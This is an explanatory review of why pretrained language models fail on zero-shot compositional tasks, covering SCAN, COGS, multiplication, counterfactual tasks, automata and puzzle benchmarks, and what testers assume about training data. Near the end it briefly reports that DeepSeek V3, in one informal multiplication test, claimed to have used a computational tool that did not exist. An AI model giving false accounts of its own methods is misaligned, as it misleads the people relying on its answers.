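# Zero-shot failures in pretrained language models: limits of the model or gaps in the training data

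## What zero-shot generalisation is and the possible causes of its failure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Zero-shot generalisation is the model's ability to carry out a task from instructions alone, with no worked examples in the prompt and no further training on the task. Current models can do this for a very wide range of tasks, but they also fail in ways that look odd to people. For example, a model may solve a problem in its simple form but fail when the same steps come in a longer chain or a new combination. Researchers have often attributed such failures to limits of the model. Whether they are right depends partly on what the training data contained, which people who didn't train the model seldom know.

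### Training and testing

Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which produces a base model, and then refine it in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the two main post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A released model has usually been through both pretraining and post-training, so either stage may have trained it on a task that a tester believes is new to it.

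The usual meaning of "zero-shot" for language models comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It distinguishes ways of posing a task without changing the model's weights. A few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100 worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. "Zero" refers only to the examples in the prompt, so the pretraining data may still contain many examples of the task. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a task when prompted or recognises a pattern from training.

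A zero-shot test can require an immediate answer or let the model write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) prompted models with examples of such reasoning and pointed out that written steps allow more computation on problems that need more steps. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can elicit these steps without examples. Developers now also train models to reason this way unprompted, so the same model may get quite different results depending on whether a test permits written steps.

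### A chain of modular additions

A small arithmetic task illustrates the remaining terms. Addition modulo 7 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 3 + 5 gives 1. A chain repeats this operation. For example, starting with 3 and adding 5, 6 and 2 in turn gives running results of 1, 0 and 2, so the answer is 2.

A single addition is the primitive, the basic operation from which harder instances are built. The difficulty level, k, is the number of additions, which is 3 here. Compositional generalisation means solving new combinations of parts that the model can already handle separately, in this case new chains of familiar additions. A model that can apply the addition table repeatedly does not need to have seen every chain. The complete table for addition modulo 7 has 49 entries, while there are 2,401 different chains with k = 3 and nearly two billion with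 k = 10.

Suppose the training data contain chains with k from 1 to 4. New chains drawn in the same way from the same range are in-distribution. A chain with k = 8 is out-of-distribution because k never exceeds 4 in the training data. A short chain can also be out-of-distribution. For example, if the number 5 occurred in training only in single additions, any longer chain with a 5 in it is a new kind of combination.

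This applies only if the model has the primitive reliably. If it gets single additions right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete only about 43% of eight-step chains without an error. *Composition Collapse* (2026) accounts for this by testing a model only on chains of facts in which it stably knows every fact. Three base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored below 15% on single facts, so almost no chains qualified. The paper calls it a category error to blame such failures on composition.

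Researchers use tasks very close to this one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trains a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on arithmetic expressions modulo 11. It sets the difficulty by the number of operators, with 10 in an easier version and 20 in a harder one. The number of steps is a convenient but incomplete measure of difficulty. In multi-step modular addition, *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) found that writing out the steps raised accuracy more when every step added the same number than when the numbers differed.

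### Tests with a known training set

Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can generalise compositionally, and the best-known tests date from before most researchers worked with large pretrained models. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. They trained recurrent networks, a standard design at the time, from scratch on one part of the set and tested them on the rest. They called this zero-shot in an older sense of the word, because the networks had practised the task at length and only the particular commands were new.

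Lake and Baroni's results depended on how they divided the commands. With a random division, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained on all commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on those that take 24 to 48, the best result was 20.8%. In the hardest division, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with all the composed commands for other verbs, and the best network got 1.2% of test commands such as "jump twice" right. When "turn left" was withheld in the same way, the best result was 90.3%. They attributed the difference to the training data, in which the left-turn action appears inside many other sequences while the jump action appears only with the bare word.

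Since they had generated the whole dataset, they could also control how many of the missing commands to add back. Accuracy on the remaining composed "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 different ones in the training set, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, applied the same design to sentences closer to natural English. The task is to translate a sentence into a logical formula, and the training set of 24,155 examples deliberately omits some uses of words and some sentence structures. For example, the word "hedgehog" occurs once in training, as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as an object. Phrases are nested at most two deep in training and between three and twelve deep in the test. Transformers and recurrent networks without any pretraining scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16–35% on sentences that required the omitted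 uses or structures. They did better on familiar words in new positions than on new sentence structures, where accuracy was zero or close to it. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, trace this kind of difference to deep properties of the tasks.

In both benchmarks, "unseen" had a definite meaning, because the network learned only from a training set the experimenters had written, and anyone could check that a combination was absent from it. It is less clear what the scores measure. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reviews criticisms that simple models can do well on SCAN without composing in any interesting way, and that incidental features of the logical formulas in COGS affect the results considerably. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ran six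 kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets, including SCAN and COGS, and compared the resulting model rankings. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.22, where 1 would mean full agreement. A low score on one such benchmark is therefore weak evidence about compositional generalisation in general, even when the training set is fully known.

### What pretraining changes

Benchmarks of this kind withhold combinations only from their own training sets. A model pretrained on web text has almost certainly already seen "hedgehog" used as a grammatical object and people told to jump twice. Sun and colleagues found that a transformer without pretraining scored 0.1% on the "jump" split of SCAN, while T5, a pretrained transformer, scored 95.0%. It is unclear from this score whether T5 composed the commands or relied on having seen the word before. Pretraining does not guarantee success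 either, since BART, another pretrained model, scored 0.4%.

Prior exposure to the withheld English combinations is unlikely to explain the whole gain from pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on non-English text or only on program code also beat models trained from scratch on SCAN and COGS, although both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Models seem to learn something from text and code that is more general than particular word combinations, which makes the scores of pretrained models even harder to interpret.

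The same uncertainty affects failures. Pretraining coverage is the range of primitives, combinations and difficulty levels in the pretraining data, and how often each occurs. A coverage gap is a difficulty level or combination that appears in the test but is absent or very rare in the training data. One can list the coverage gaps for SCAN, but usually not for a commercial model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, notes that an opaque training mixture makes it hard to state which kinds of task the data cover.

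Publishing the training data solves only part of the problem. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) split compositionality into systematicity, the ability to understand new combinations of known constituents, and productivity, the ability to understand complex expressions never encountered before. They tested only systematicity. Testing productivity requires proof that an expression is new to the model, and even an open pretraining corpus is so large that one can hardly search it for anything beyond exact matches. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that a typo is new to it. This restores the certainty SCAN gave about what is new to a model, but the model studied is much smaller.

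*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (Bogin, Gupta and Berant, 2022) suggests that a good deal of information about why a model fails is lost when the training set is unavailable. Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned four models on many known train/test splits of five datasets, in which the task is to translate questions into small programs. All four models succeeded or failed together on 75–87% of the test items, depending on the dataset, compared with the 16–57% expected by chance. An item tended to be hard when its program contained a small connected piece that was missing from the fine-tuning data, unless the data contained a similar piece. They concluded that difficulty depends mostly on the item and the training data, and little on the choice of model. However, all four were pretrained transformers, so shared gaps in their pretraining may account for some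 of the agreement. Someone who tests a commercial model has the item but not the training data, which is a reason to state any assumptions about that data.

### Four explanations of a failure

Take a model that solves chains of up to four modular additions and fails at eight. Four different explanations would fit that observation.

Zero-shot failure may occur because the architecture cannot do the task. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next piece of text, so a model that answers immediately can do only a fixed depth of computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) compares two tasks with the same number of steps. Modular addition is easy for transformers because they can sum the numbers all together instead of in order. Composing a long series of rearrangements of five objects depends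 on the order, and shallow transformers cannot do it without writing out intermediate steps (the proof assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory). This kind of limit therefore depends on the type of computation and on whether the test lets the model write out its steps.

Zero-shot failure can also occur when the architecture could represent a solution but training does not find it. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data, and many different settings may fit equally well. On COGS, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across runs that differed only in the random seed, so the architecture and data did not fully determine what the network learned. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) trained transformers on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. They generalised well on counting and sorting but poorly on addition and parity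 (whether a string has an even or odd number of ones). The paper expressly does not present this as a fundamental limitation of transformers. Because the test inputs were longer than any in training, a lack of long examples could also explain the poor results.

That shortage is itself an explanation. The data may have held many chains with up to four additions and hardly any with eight, and the model may have learned a procedure that works only up to four. This would combine a coverage gap with an extrapolation failure, in which a model succeeds at the difficulty levels it was trained on but fails at harder ones. The gap would not matter if the model could extrapolate. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) explains its results in a similar way. Models that answered 97% of questions about single facts answered about 1% of questions that required joining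 two or three facts, whatever the size of the model, and the paper attributes this to pretraining rather than capacity.

Whether an extrapolation failure counts as a defect in the model is debatable. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their results could be seen as trivially confirming a basic principle of machine learning, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They replied that people generalise to unseen cases once they know the rule, and that the SCAN training data contained enough evidence to learn the rules. On that view the failure is a defect, but it differs from a model limit because it goes away once the training data contain enough examples of the harder level. Model limits are failures that would remain even with such data, and they include limits of the architecture and of training.

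Finally, the model may have the ability, but the test may fail to show it. Such a test fault can come from the prompt, the output format, a length limit or the scoring. Brown and colleagues called zero-shot prompts "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what form the answer should take. Sun and colleagues found that exact-match scoring marked outputs wrong for slightly different spacing or for symbols missing from the model's vocabulary, so they had to normalise the outputs first. In the chain of additions, a model might work through all eight steps correctly but reach the length limit just before giving the answer.

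A failure can have several causes. Lake and Baroni tested whether their networks failed on long SCAN commands only because they stopped too early. When they forced the output to the right length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping accounted for a large part of the failure but not all of it.

The distinction matters for forecasting AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes present capabilities as "jagged", strong on some difficult tasks and weak on some simple ones, and finds substantial uncertainty about whether current shortcomings will be resolved. A limit of the architecture should persist until developers change the design or let the model write out its steps. A gap in the training data may close with the next training run, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing why. A failure caused by a faulty test is not a shortcoming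 of the model.

The choice of remedy also depends on the cause, and a wrong guess can waste resources. Kim and Linzen tried two remedies on COGS. A transformer five times as large did no better. Raising the number of training examples for each withheld word from one to 100 significantly improved accuracy on sentences that put a familiar word into a familiar structure, but did not affect accuracy on sentences with new structures.

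## Reported failures on compositional and symbolic tasks

Many reports of failure in large language models draw conclusions about the models themselves, for example that they recite instead of reasoning or that transformers cannot handle long problems. How well the results support these conclusions depends on the task, the prompt and the researchers' assumptions about pretraining.

### Multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming

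*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three tasks that people can solve by repeating simple steps. The first is multiplication of numbers with up to five digits. The second is a logic grid puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each person owns. The third is a dynamic programming problem, in which the solver picks the numbers with the largest sum from a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5, without picking two neighbours. In the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

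They described each task as a computation graph, a diagram whose nodes are the values an algorithm computes and whose arrows connect each value to those it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49 on paper, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3, carries the 6, and then computes 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. The depth of the graph is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, a rough measure of how many values the solver must keep track of at once. Both grow with the size of the problem. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine one-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25.

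The study's zero-shot tests, run between January and May 2023, used models as their developers had released them. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy on the three tasks fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not change the trend. Dziri and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not teach models to combine basic operations, especially as problems grow.

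"Faith and Fate: Limits of Transformers on Compositionality" (Dziri et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-3 might fail at multiplication, dynamic programming and logic puzzles because its pretraining data contained too few examples. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 dynamic programming problems and 41,000 puzzles that they had generated. The multiplications included nearly every product of numbers with up to three digits, apart from those held back for testing. GPT-3 then did very well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when it was trained to write out every step, and when it was trained for much longer in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000.

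The fine-tuning part of the study used known training data, unlike the zero-shot part, so it supports a more specific conclusion. GPT-3 could learn to multiply three-digit numbers, which means its failure at that size was not a limit of the architecture. However, it still failed to extrapolate to sizes beyond the fine-tuning data. *OMEGA* (2025) later applied a similar design to a wider range of mathematics.

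Dziri and colleagues also examined how the fine-tuned GPT-3 reached its answers. They took each step of a solution together with everything it depended on, and counted how often the same computation appeared in the fine-tuning data. These computations were significantly more frequent for questions the model got right than for those it got wrong, in both multiplication and dynamic programming. The researchers inferred that the model matches parts of a problem to parts it has seen, instead of applying a general method. However, this is a correlation, and common computations may also be easier, such as steps without a carry.

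Some partly correct answers have a similar explanation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Models learned both regularities, so their wrong answers looked closer to real calculation than they were. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from that training set, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written work with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suggested that these products and their answers may be frequent in the pretraining data, but they could not check this.

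They also argued mathematically that accuracy must fall on long problems. Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that a model which has gone wrong returns to the right value by luck with probability at most c. The probability s_n of having the right value after n steps then satisfies

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s_{n−1} + c

As n grows, the upper bound approaches c/(c + ε), which is close to zero when lucky recoveries are much rarer than errors. The argument applies to any solver with a constant error rate, including a person with pencil and paper, so it is not evidence of a weakness specific to transformers. It also does not establish how long a problem must be before accuracy collapses, which depends on the size of ε. A model that checks its work can also recover from errors more often than it would by luck.

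### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of tasks instead of their size. They took 11 tasks that models handle well and wrote "counterfactual" variants, which require the same procedure under different assumptions. Two-digit addition used base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10. An invented language that numbers list items from one instead of zero replaced Python. Chess openings started with the knights and bishops swapped. Other tasks involved logic, compass directions, drawing, music and a card game.

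Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 zero-shot. The models scored above chance on most of the variants but consistently and substantially below their scores on the standard versions. They concluded that models may have some abstract skill at these tasks but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

A model might do badly on a variant because it ignored the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question that depends on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. A model that answers correctly has at least used the new rule. Comparing results on the variant and the original task also requires the two to be about equally hard, which is easier to arrange for addition in base 9 than for drawing a house upside down.

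*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on variants of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. The paper states that it did not aim to guarantee that the variants were absent from the pretraining data. It assumed only that most examples of a task in ordinary text follow the standard conditions. This assumption is weaker and more plausible than complete absence, but it means that a coverage gap could explain the results, since a model that had seen as much arithmetic in base 9 as in base 10 might do equally well in both. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) also relates accuracy to how common a task is.

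Newer models still have some trouble with unusual bases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models zero-shot problems in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. They measured pass@32, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. One seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left 6% unsolved at three digits and 74% at four.

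Part of this contrast comes from comparing multiplication with addition, and part may come from the length limit. Liu and colleagues cut answers off at 10,240 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, so some may have been cut off before they finished. A single attempt can also reveal little about which problems a model can solve. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts.

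### Chained grade-school problems

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tests models on pairs of word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics questions. The answer to the first problem is used as a number in the second, so the difficulty comes from joining two problems that a model can solve separately. A model that gets 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second right should solve about 81% of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues called the shortfall from this expected score the reasoning gap.

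This was not a zero-shot test, because each prompt contained eight worked examples. The gap was small for the largest models of the time and large for cheaper ones from the same developers:

| Family | Larger model | Gap (points) | Smaller model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini | 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
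| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |

The smaller models did about as well or only slightly worse on the original questions. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that high benchmark scores had obscured systematic differences in reasoning. They attributed the gap to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second question.

They also checked whether models had memorised the test. Most models did about as well on questions with changed numbers as on the originals, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation. But this check doesn't measure pretraining coverage. A model can do equally well on original and altered single problems because its training data contained many like them, and still have seen very few chained problems.

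One of their training experiments suggests that this could matter. They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on ordinary GSM8K problems. Accuracy on chained problems rose for the first 100 training steps but had dropped by step 400, even though accuracy on single problems kept rising. GPT-4o had almost no gap in the same test, so not all language models had this failure even in 2024.

### Finite automata on unseen problems

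The 2026 studies test more recent models and draw broader conclusions. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to construct deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. An automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's, for example, needs only two states, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count.

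The models received either an English description or a regular expression (a formula for a set of strings) and had to return the complete automaton. All three answered all 50 textbook knowledge questions correctly. Shelat and colleagues then compared the models' performance on 90 "seen" construction problems, whose solutions are available online, and 180 "unseen" ones. They wrote 60 of the unseen problems by hand, combining conditions that rarely occur together. For the other 120, they generated random automata and derived the matching regular expressions algebraically.

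| Problems | Prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen | Zero-shot, direct answer | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Unseen | Zero-shot, direct answer | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Unseen | Chain of thought | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| Unseen | Chain of thought with one worked example | 19.3% | 55.9% | 28.1% |
| Unseen | Several construction methods explored | 24.1% | Timed out | 54.0% |

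Shelat and colleagues concluded that success on the seen problems reflects mainly memorisation, and that the drop on unseen ones specifically reflects a failure of compositional generalisation. This conclusion depends on the unseen problems being new to the models. They searched textbooks, code repositories and, for the handwritten problems, the top 100 Google results, and found no matches, but acknowledged that the problems could still be in the pretraining data. Even if the problems are absent, searching for particular problems reveals little about how many others of similar difficulty the data contain.

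The unseen problems also seem to be harder, which complicates the comparison. Of the 180, 74 fall into the hard category, which for regular expressions means deep nesting and automata with at least 13 states. The paper's main example compares strings whose third-to-last symbol is a with strings whose fourth-to-last symbol is a and in which bb never comes before an a. All three models solved the seen version and failed on the unseen one. But tracking the third-to-last symbol takes 8 states, and tracking the fourth-to-last takes 16, even without the rule about bb. A model with no memorised solutions could do worse on the larger problem. Comparing seen and unseen problems with the same number of states would separate novelty from difficulty.

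The prompt also affected the results. Gemini scored almost 25 points higher when the prompt led it through several methods of construction than when it answered directly, so part of its low score came from its approach to the problem rather than a missing ability. Grok often ran out of time with this prompt. Shelat and colleagues counted those cases as failures but noted that they need not reflect a limit of its reasoning.

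The failures that remained after the models received hints are harder to explain away. The first hint listed strings that the model's automaton had classified wrongly, the next described the kind of error, and the last gave its exact location. With these hints, the models eventually solved all the easy problems they had failed. On the hard ones, 54% of GPT-5.1's failures, 45% of Gemini's and 39% of Grok's remained unsolved. These models evidently had trouble keeping a large automaton consistent, even with the error pointed out. The study did not test whether more training on large automata would have helped.

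### Nine puzzles at increasing levels

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy against difficulty on nine families of puzzles. It extended the approach of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses beyond a certain complexity. The six models tested were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen Plus, in their reasoning modes where available.

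Each puzzle family had one zero-shot prompt, which gave the rules, asked for step-by-step reasoning and specified an output format. Only the puzzle changed between levels, which ran from 1, a check that the model understood the rules and format, to 5 or 6. A program checked every solution and accepted only those that were completely valid.

| Puzzle | What makes it harder | Main results |
|---|---|---|
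| Tower of Hanoi | More disks | All solved levels 1 and 2; at level 4 all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed |
| Water jugs | Larger jugs, harder targets | All solved levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4; none solved level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability (making a logical formula true) | More variables and conditions | All solved levels 1 and 2; GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
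| Checker jumping | More pieces | Several collapsed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest; all collapsed by levels 5 and 6 |
| Graph colouring | More points and connections | Strong results up to level 3; GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did best at middle levels |
| River crossing | More passengers, smaller boat | All but GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro often collapsed from level 2 |
| Rubik's Cube | Longer scrambles | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
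| Sudoku | Fewer given digits | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved level 1; none solved a higher level |
| Cryptarithmetic (letters that stand for digits) | More letters, longer sums | Moderate to high average pass rates |

Across all puzzles and levels, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The average pass rate fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. Utsho and colleagues concluded that the models are fundamentally limited in tracking a changing state, satisfying many conditions at once and planning ahead. They expect that overcoming these limitations will probably require changing the architecture or combining the models with other kinds of software.

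Their argument relies heavily on the shape of the decline. They hypothesised that a model that carries out an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on pattern matching should collapse abruptly. But a constant error rate can also produce an abrupt collapse when the number of steps in the solution grows quickly. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that follows the correct algorithm and gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve seven disks (127 moves) about 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. A sharp drop is therefore not enough to distinguish the two kinds of model. Utsho and colleagues themselves give essentially the formula used in this calculation.

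The test's design may also have caused some of the collapses. A "collapse" in this study means that the model gave no complete, readable solution within its token budget. Utsho and colleagues set the budget high enough for the lower levels and deliberately did not raise it for the higher ones, where solutions can be far longer. In Sudoku, four of the six models failed at the level meant to check whether they understood the rules and the format, which is a reason to examine the format before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

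Utsho and colleagues say little about pretraining coverage. They mention that the data may contain some of the puzzles or close variants, particularly of classic problems, which would inflate scores. They recommend newly generated puzzles to reduce this risk. They do not estimate how often the data contain the harder levels, although a shortage of these would make accuracy fall at the same point as a limit of the model. Differences between models also weaken the idea of a shared limit. GPT-5 Pro solved the hardest satisfiability problems tested, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube tested.

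Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) report a smaller zero-shot test in *Reasoning Core*. They built generators with adjustable difficulty for tasks in planning, logic, grammar and equation solving, and gave GPT-5 200 problems per task at an easy and a hard setting. GPT-5 failed more often at the hard setting on most tasks. They generate this kind of data to train models and present it as going beyond standard pretraining corpora, so they read a low score partly as a sign of what the training data lack. However, they assume this gap rather than measure it in GPT-5's data.

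### Which failures have gone

Multiplication is the easiest of these tasks to track over time. GPT-4 scored 59% on three-digit multiplication in 2023. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of such problems without writing any steps. Frontier models still cannot do five-digit multiplication without written steps.

Models can solve much harder problems when they can write out their work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication of up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all the models failed at 15. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), consists of seven multiplication problems, each posed five times, ranging from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude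 Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, possibly in part because the scoring program had rounded the expected answer and could have marked an exact one wrong. The two numbers, 987,654,321 and 123,456,789, probably appear together in online trivia, so a model that answers correctly today could be doing so from memory. Seven fixed products are also a limited test, because small changes to the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes. The update is good evidence that the best models have improved, but weaker evidence that they can multiply any two nine-digit numbers.

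A model that can run code can multiply numbers of any practical length exactly by writing a few lines of Python and copying the result. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar benefit on their chained problems when models wrote programs that were then executed. Accuracy rose by 2% in relative terms for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and by 149% for the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. Scores with tools therefore measure whether a system can complete the task, while those without tools better reflect what the model can compute itself. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek V3 obscured this distinction by claiming to have used a reliable computational tool that did not exist.

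Small models without post-training still fail at multi-digit multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small base models on 16,991 multiplications of varied length and found patterns in their mistakes. In small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right of the answer mostly had the correct parity, while wrong digits further left were more often off by one, as happens with a mistaken carry. These models seem to have learned part of the calculation. Since some models no longer fail at multi-digit multiplication and others still do, claims about "current" language models need to name the model and the date. This also applies to claims about the automata and the nine puzzles, because the GPT and Gemini versions tested already have successors.

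When a later model of the same general kind succeeds, the failure was a limit of the earlier model, not of every model of that kind. For example, GPT-4's score on three-digit products is no longer evidence that transformers in general cannot compute them. But the later success does not show why the failure went away. OpenAI could have changed the model's size, data and training method between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, and outsiders cannot vary these one at a time. Multiplication problems are also easy to generate, so a developer who reads about a failure can train a model directly on the missing level of difficulty.

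Researchers can isolate the cause of a failure in small experiments. When Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, more data was enough to correct the failures, but only at the problem sizes the data covered. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a case where changing the training method fixed the problem. Models with between two and 12 layers all scored below 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard fine-tuning. When the researchers added a training objective that made the two-layer model predict the running sums of the calculation, its accuracy rose to 99% without extra layers or written-out steps.

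## Stating what the pretraining data are assumed to contain

Reporting that a language model fails on new combinations means claiming both that its answers are wrong and that its training data lack those combinations. Anyone with access to the model can check the answers, but few people can check the training data, and many reports simply assume that the combinations were new. Because the meaning of the failure depends on whether they were, testers should state what they assume the training data contain, and why.

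### Shifts that nobody checked

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing. It classified each experiment along five axes: its motivation, the type of generalisation it tests, the type of shift between the datasets, the source of that shift, and the locus of the shift, meaning the stages of training and testing between which it occurs.

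They define the types of shift with probabilities. If x is an input and y is the correct output, then

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

and two datasets can differ in either factor. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that gives the answer stays the same. This happens when a model trained on chains of up to four modular additions has to solve chains of eight. In a label shift, the same input has a different correct answer. For example, 7 + 5 is 12 in base 10 and 13 in base 9. A prompt that names the base changes the input too, which turns the label shift into a covariate shift.

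A researcher has to know something about both datasets to place an experiment in one of these categories. For many of the experiments, researchers claimed to test generalisation but neither verified a shift nor grounded it in earlier research. Hupkes and colleagues call this an "assumed shift". Some researchers found the shift plausible from general knowledge of language, and others had no access to the training data. Still others had the data but published no extensive analysis of it, as in the review's example, the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues.

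The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years before the review. Most of them occurred where researchers tested a pretrained model without further training, as in zero-shot evaluation. Hupkes and colleagues suspected that the main cause of the rise was the growing use of very large training corpora, many of them private, and thought the field was moving in the wrong direction. The review ends in 2022, but the suspected cause remains. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes information about commercial systems as increasingly scarce.

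### What counts as a shift after pretraining

Even with full access to the data, it is not obvious which datasets to compare. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* how to define a distribution shift for a model that already contains abundant information from pretraining. If researchers fine-tune such a model on one dataset and test it on another, the difference between those two datasets may matter little. A drop in accuracy may instead reflect how the test data differ from the pretraining and fine-tuning data combined.

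Yu and colleagues support this with earlier studies in which training only a linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network worked better on several generalisation tasks than fine-tuning the whole network. It also outperformed some algorithms designed specifically for generalisation. They infer that good use of the pretrained weights, rather than generalisation from the training set to the test set, explains much of the performance that such tests measure.

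Researchers describe two ways to ensure that a model has not trained on the test items, but they consider the problem open. One is to train every model from scratch, which is accurate but expensive for large models. The other is to collect new test data. The image dataset ObjectNet consists of new photographs of objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, which no model existing at the time could have trained on. Models pretrained on an older image collection did far worse on these photographs. But developers may later add the photographs, or similar ones, to their training data. A claim that test items are new therefore needs a date, because it may not hold for later models.

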